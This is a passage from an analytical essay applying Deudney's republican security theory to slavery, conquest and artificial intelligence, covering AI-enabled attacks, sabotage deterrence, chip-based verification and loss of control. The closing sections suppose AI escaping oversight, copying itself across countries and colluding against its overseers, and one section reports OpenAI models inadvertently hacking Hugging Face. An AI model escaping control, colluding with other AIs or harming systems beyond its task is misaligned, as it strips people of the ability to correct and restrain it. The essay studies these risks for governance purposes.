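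Deudney's continuum of arms control partly explains how governments could leave anarchy without conquest. They could begin with shallow measures and adopt deeper ones as they came to trust the inspections. But this doesn't explain why they would ever give up the right to withdraw, and Deudney admits that inherited theory offers little help with the final exit from anarchy.

Morgenthau thought a world state would need a society behind it. According to Scheuerman, in *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform*, other realists of his generation also wanted reformers to create a "supranational society" that could support one. Morgenthau applied similar reasoning to the American union, which he saw as an event in the history of a single nation. Deudney replies that ethnic identity can't explain American independence, because in that case the French Canadians would have rebelled and the English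 colonists would not. This is a good point about independence in 1776, but it is weaker when applied to the union of 1787, since most of the colonists who formed it shared a language, a legal tradition and a recent war. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, also reject the idea that the system would work internationally. Reilly thinks Deudney trusts procedures too much, because checks and balances need officials with some honesty and public spirit, and many states with excellent constitutions have failed.

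### Slavery and conquest

The Philadelphian system failed about one in eight of the people who lived under it, judged by Deudney's own measure, security-from-violence. In 1860 nearly four million of the country's inhabitants were slaves, whom their owners could legally whip and sell. Their number had grown more than fivefold from about 700,000 in 1790, which is evidence against Deudney's treatment of slavery in *Bounding Power* as a relic of the society that came before liberalism.

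Deudney is more candid about Native Americans in the notes to *The Philadelphian system*. He writes that the United States committed "numerous aggressions" against tribes with extensive participatory democracy, and that this casts doubt on the claim that democracies don't fight each other. Yet he also says the frontier let Americans satisfy their hunger for land through migration and purchase rather than through the popular imperialism of ancient Athens. People already lived on that land, and American soldiers drove many of them off it. The union also took about half of Mexico's territory, counting Texas.

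A world union would have no outsiders to conquer, so this may matter less for Deudney's proposal than for his history. Slavery matters more, because the slaves lived inside the union and the restraints on its government helped their owners. Southern senators could block federal action against slavery, and the federal army was too small to threaten it. Lieberman (2025) finds that American military power has often endangered democracy. The main exceptions came after the Civil War and during the civil rights movement, when the federal government used force to make the country more democratic. If a union keeps its central government too weak to oppress anyone, that government may also be unable to stop members from oppressing their own people.

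Deudney would have to say what a world union should do about a member government that kills its subjects. The American constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government, and a world union could demand the same of its members. But then the illiberal nuclear powers would have even more reason to stay out and keep their missiles. If the union accepted them as they are, it might end the danger of nuclear war but still leave more than a billion people under governments they can't restrain.

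## What the theory implies for artificial intelligence

Deudney seems never to have applied *Bounding Power* to artificial intelligence in print, though he has written about fast technological change in general and about AI in passing. Deudney (2018) argued in *Turbo Change* that science and industry have made change faster, larger and more disruptive in violence, the environment and information, while people remain poor at forecasting it and their institutions adjust too slowly. He also rejected the metaphor of the "global village", which he had used in the subtitle of *Bounding Power*, and instead compared humanity's situation to a mat of debris floating down a narrowing river. The new metaphor is much gloomier, since a village has some way of settling quarrels.

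Deudney addresses AI more directly, though briefly, in *Dark Skies*, his 2020 book against colonising space. Its blurb lists "runaway artificial superintelligence" among the catastrophes that threaten the planet, and he names AI with genetic engineering and nanotechnology as technologies that worry him. He thinks space settlements would make the danger worse, because people on Earth couldn't stop a distant colony from building a hostile AI. Roy (2020), in a review also titled *Dark Skies*, replies that AI is so useful that someone will build it anyway, unless a totalitarian world government prevents this. Roy suggests doing dangerous research at isolated space stations that could be destroyed in an emergency, though an AI program, unlike a germ, could escape by radio.

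Deudney's 2023 interview and 2024 chapter were about nuclear weapons, so readers have to infer what his theory implies for AI. He might disagree with their conclusions.

### Whether AI makes anarchy more dangerous

Under the first half of the theory, AI matters if it increases violence interdependence. Many common worries about AI, such as unemployment, don't count because they involve no physical attack. A stolen password doesn't count either, unless it gives access to the controls of something like a power station.

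In December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

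Cryptography gives computers some of the protection that mountains gave Florence, and AI has now found weaknesses in it. But people can build a new barrier here, which they can't do against missiles. In Deudney's terms, this looks more like strong interdependence than intense interdependence, provided that defenders finish the new barrier before an attacker finds the same weaknesses. The companies pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

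Other events in 2026 suggest the same thing. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that serious AI-enabled attacks were months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. None of these events is known to have caused any deaths.

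In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how cyberattacks on infrastructure could kill people. Hackers could switch enough digital thermostats on and off to cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. They could also falsify the sensor readings at a water plant. The three think attackers have the advantage because many of these systems run old, unpatched software.

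They consider biology at least as dangerous. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. With AI's help, a similar group might make a contagious disease. By 2025 some models without safeguards beat experts on many virology tests, but growing a pathogen is harder than passing a test. Aum tried and failed to make biological weapons despite having trained scientists and plenty of money. If it mainly lacked knowledge, AI makes a similar group much more dangerous, but if it lacked laboratory skill, the effect may be smaller.

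Deudney thinks nuclear missiles already make interdependence intense across the planet, so AI can't enlarge the area that he thinks needs a common government. But it can increase the number of actors in that area who are able to kill on a large scale, which is the problem he calls omniviolence. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine AI that locates the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which retaliation depends. Deterrence theorists would then lose their best reply to Deudney. AI therefore adds most to the case for common government among people who weren't persuaded by the danger of nuclear weapons alone.

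### Whether AI frees rulers from restraint

The second half of the theory is about restraining rulers, who have always needed other people's help. When Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, nearly all his senior officers deserted him, and he succeeded only because the ordinary soldiers didn't. The researcher Tom Davidson argues that AI could let a small group seize or entrench power by doing the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such a group now needs. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, he gives roughly a 50 percent chance that, within the next five years, an "intelligence explosion" will begin to compress decades of technological progress into a few years. He says political institutions have "no serious strategy" for it.

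This argument fits republican theory well. The Massachusetts militiamen who refused to fight indebted farmers in 1786 restrained their government, although no constitution listed them as a restraint. Locke feared a man who commanded 100,000 others. Those men could desert, but 100,000 copies of a program trained to obey one person might never do so. Surveillance also used to require many people. The East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch 16 million people. A government using AI could read everyone's messages with a much smaller staff.

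The argument about helpers doesn't depend on Davidson's date, which is a guess. It depends more on how soon machines can do physical work, since a ruler still needs people to make arrests. Developers can also train models to refuse unlawful orders. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into "model specs", the documents that set out how a developer wants its models to behave. A developer could add respect for the constitution in the same way. But whoever can retrain the model can remove the rule, so a republic would have to divide authority over retraining among several bodies, as the American founders divided command of the militia.

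Deudney's theory is harder to apply to companies, because he writes mostly about governments. *Digital Domination* (2025) draws on a different group of republican theorists, including Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit, to argue that people are unfree if they can't hold algorithms and their developers accountable. This complaint is broader than Deudney's, since a company can have arbitrary power over what people read without endangering their bodies. His theory applies once a company controls something that could endanger them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first. This was a sensible decision, but a company can drop a restraint it has chosen for itself.

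### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each government spies on its rivals' AI projects. If a rival seems about to produce superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task), or to lose control of its AI, the others sabotage the project. They might first secretly corrupt the model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments are already in this situation, because big data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of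 dollars.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) gives each great power something like Calhoun's negative power, since each can stop its rivals' most dangerous AI projects without ruling those rivals. But no common authority decides when a government may use that power. A government also has to guess whether a half-trained model is about to become dangerous, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. It may attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one has succeeded. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons also risks nuclear war.

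MAIM does even less about hierarchy at home. It might keep one government from ruling the others, but each could still turn the AI it already has on its own people. The strategy also asks states to build up their armed forces with AI, which continues the real-state habit of concentrating violence. Its best features from a republican point of view go beyond sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for inspections and "joint off-switches", and doesn't expect the standoff to last for decades.

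### Control by one state or project

A state that got far enough ahead in AI might end anarchy by itself. An American congressional commission has proposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and some supporters hope it would bring lasting dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that rivals could see the site from satellites and would probably attack it before the project succeeded. They add that the project would need many Chinese nationals among its researchers.

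If the project did succeed, everyone else would depend on the winner's good intentions. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that ordinary promises would work. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state with overwhelming power, and a later president may want different things from the one who promised. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking his word to an enemy. A stronger guarantee would make the threatening act difficult or impossible, but the most effective mechanisms they discuss depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet. They are more hopeful if rivals aren't sure that the United States could dominate them, or would want to, because a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

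Republican theorists have long had a version of this worry, that the subjects of a good king are unsafe because nothing restrains his heir. It doesn't help much if the winner is a republic. The American Constitution protected citizens from their government but did very little for Native Americans. Foreigners under a dominant American AI would have no vote and no army that could resist it.

Someone could still prefer this to a race that ends in catastrophe for everyone. Both are unacceptable under Deudney's theory, which is little help to someone who has to choose between them.

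### Mutual restraint and verification

Deudney would presumably favour mutual restraint, but governments have agreed to very little of it so far. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi called for safeguards at that summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

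They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, and that Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

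A rule that a human must be involved in any decision to attack could slow that decision, since people take longer than machines to decide. But the rule restrains the machine and not the person who commands it, so a president could order an unprovoked attack without breaking the rule.

Britain's "Manchester Compact" on AI is still only a proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks come closest to restraint in Deudney's sense, if the checkers could enter American and Chinese laboratories and a bad report had consequences. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants humans to keep control of AI, but that goal doesn't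 specify which humans should have it.

The most promising technical proposals concern chips. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that tamper-evident cameras could confirm that chips are where their owner declared. A chip could also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known places, and could stop working unless it regularly received a coded permission. Hendrycks and colleagues want these measures mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers.

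A republican security theorist could adapt the permission system by requiring several governments to approve the largest training runs. No government could then start a dangerous project alone on chips with these locks, because any of the others could stop it. This power would have to be limited to such training runs, because a government that could also switch off another country's hospital computers would have a new weapon. The codes would also have to withstand attacks by AI, which is less safe to assume after the discoveries of 2026.

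### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of the writers doubt that nuclear institutions could simply be copied. One reason is that AI has so many peaceful uses. If governments dismantled every warhead, ordinary people would lose almost nothing they use, whereas limits on AI could deprive them of medicines and income. *Dark Skies* (2023), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, complains that Deudney seems "mostly blind or indifferent" to the benefits of the technologies he opposes. This criticism is much stronger for AI than for the bomb.

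Peaceful uses also make inspection more intrusive. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that find traditional arms control ill-suited to AI as capable as people, and proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications. But a model that finds flaws in software can help someone repair or exploit them, so inspectors might need to watch what people do with it. An authority that watched so much of ordinary life would itself be dangerous, which is a serious problem for Deudney because the measures that reduce anarchy would then increase hierarchy.

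Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the beginning. An agreement between governments to limit AI therefore works only if each can make its companies comply. Governments already regulate companies, so this may be easier than disarming a rival. But a government that took over its AI companies to enforce the agreement would gain the kind of power that worries Davidson. Rivals may also see little difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American power.

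Software is also easy to copy. A model consists largely of its "weights", the numbers that training produces, and a thief can copy them and send them across the world, which nobody can do with plutonium. Controls on chips can slow the training of new models, but they can't undo a leak, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Secrecy probably won't solve this. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security like that at Los Alamos would let key ideas out. Easy copying also makes disarmament harder, since inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile but can't confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a program.

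Some researchers are more hopeful about verification. In a study included in Hatz's review, Baker argues that verification could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. That seems plausible for training very large models, but much less so for small or stolen ones.

The politics also differ, because Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb did and no comparable event has produced agreement about AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it would have preserved American superiority. They think the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable. Chinese leaders could likewise object to any limit on chips that preserved America's lead.

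Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences, because knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Applying Deudney's theory to AI therefore means separating its general principle from his nuclear remedies. People may still need restraints that extend as far as the danger does, even though storing warheads away from missiles has no close equivalent in software.

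### AI as an uncontrolled actor

Deudney's theory is about human beings who threaten and restrain one another. The rough equality that Hobbes saw between the weak and the strong makes people easier to restrain, since even a tyrant has to sleep and can't be everywhere. An AI that outthought everyone and kept copies of itself in many countries would lack these weaknesses. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds, and that much of their reasoning depends on this. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly criticises policies that treat every AI system as a product or tool.

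The accidental attack on Hugging Face shows that AI can already do harm its developers didn't intend, though that is far from an AI nobody can stop. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control of AI. Someone might release a dangerous system on purpose, or AI might improve itself faster than anyone could supervise. Armies and companies might also hand over one decision after another to avoid falling behind their rivals, until people could no longer run things themselves.

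Republican theory is most useful for this last case. Rome kept its Senate after Augustus took power, and a country could similarly keep its elections after the important decisions had moved to machines. Citizens who noticed in time could insist on keeping people who know how to do the work and have the authority to take it back. Other countries would have to do the same, or theirs would be at a competitive disadvantage, so the problem is partly one of anarchy among states.

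The first half of the theory also applies to an AI that escapes. If a single laboratory could release something that endangered everyone, no country could protect itself by being careful at home. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race would accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. On Deudney's reasoning, people in other countries should have some power to stop a government from taking that risk on their behalf.

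It is much less clear how anyone could restrain an AI that had already become more capable than its overseers. One could try to divide power among several AI systems and have them watch one another, as a constitution divides it among officials. But copies of the same model, or models with similar training, might make the same mistakes or cooperate against the people they were supposed to protect. Officials can conspire too, but they live among the people they govern and are usually vulnerable to the same disasters, which an AI might not be.
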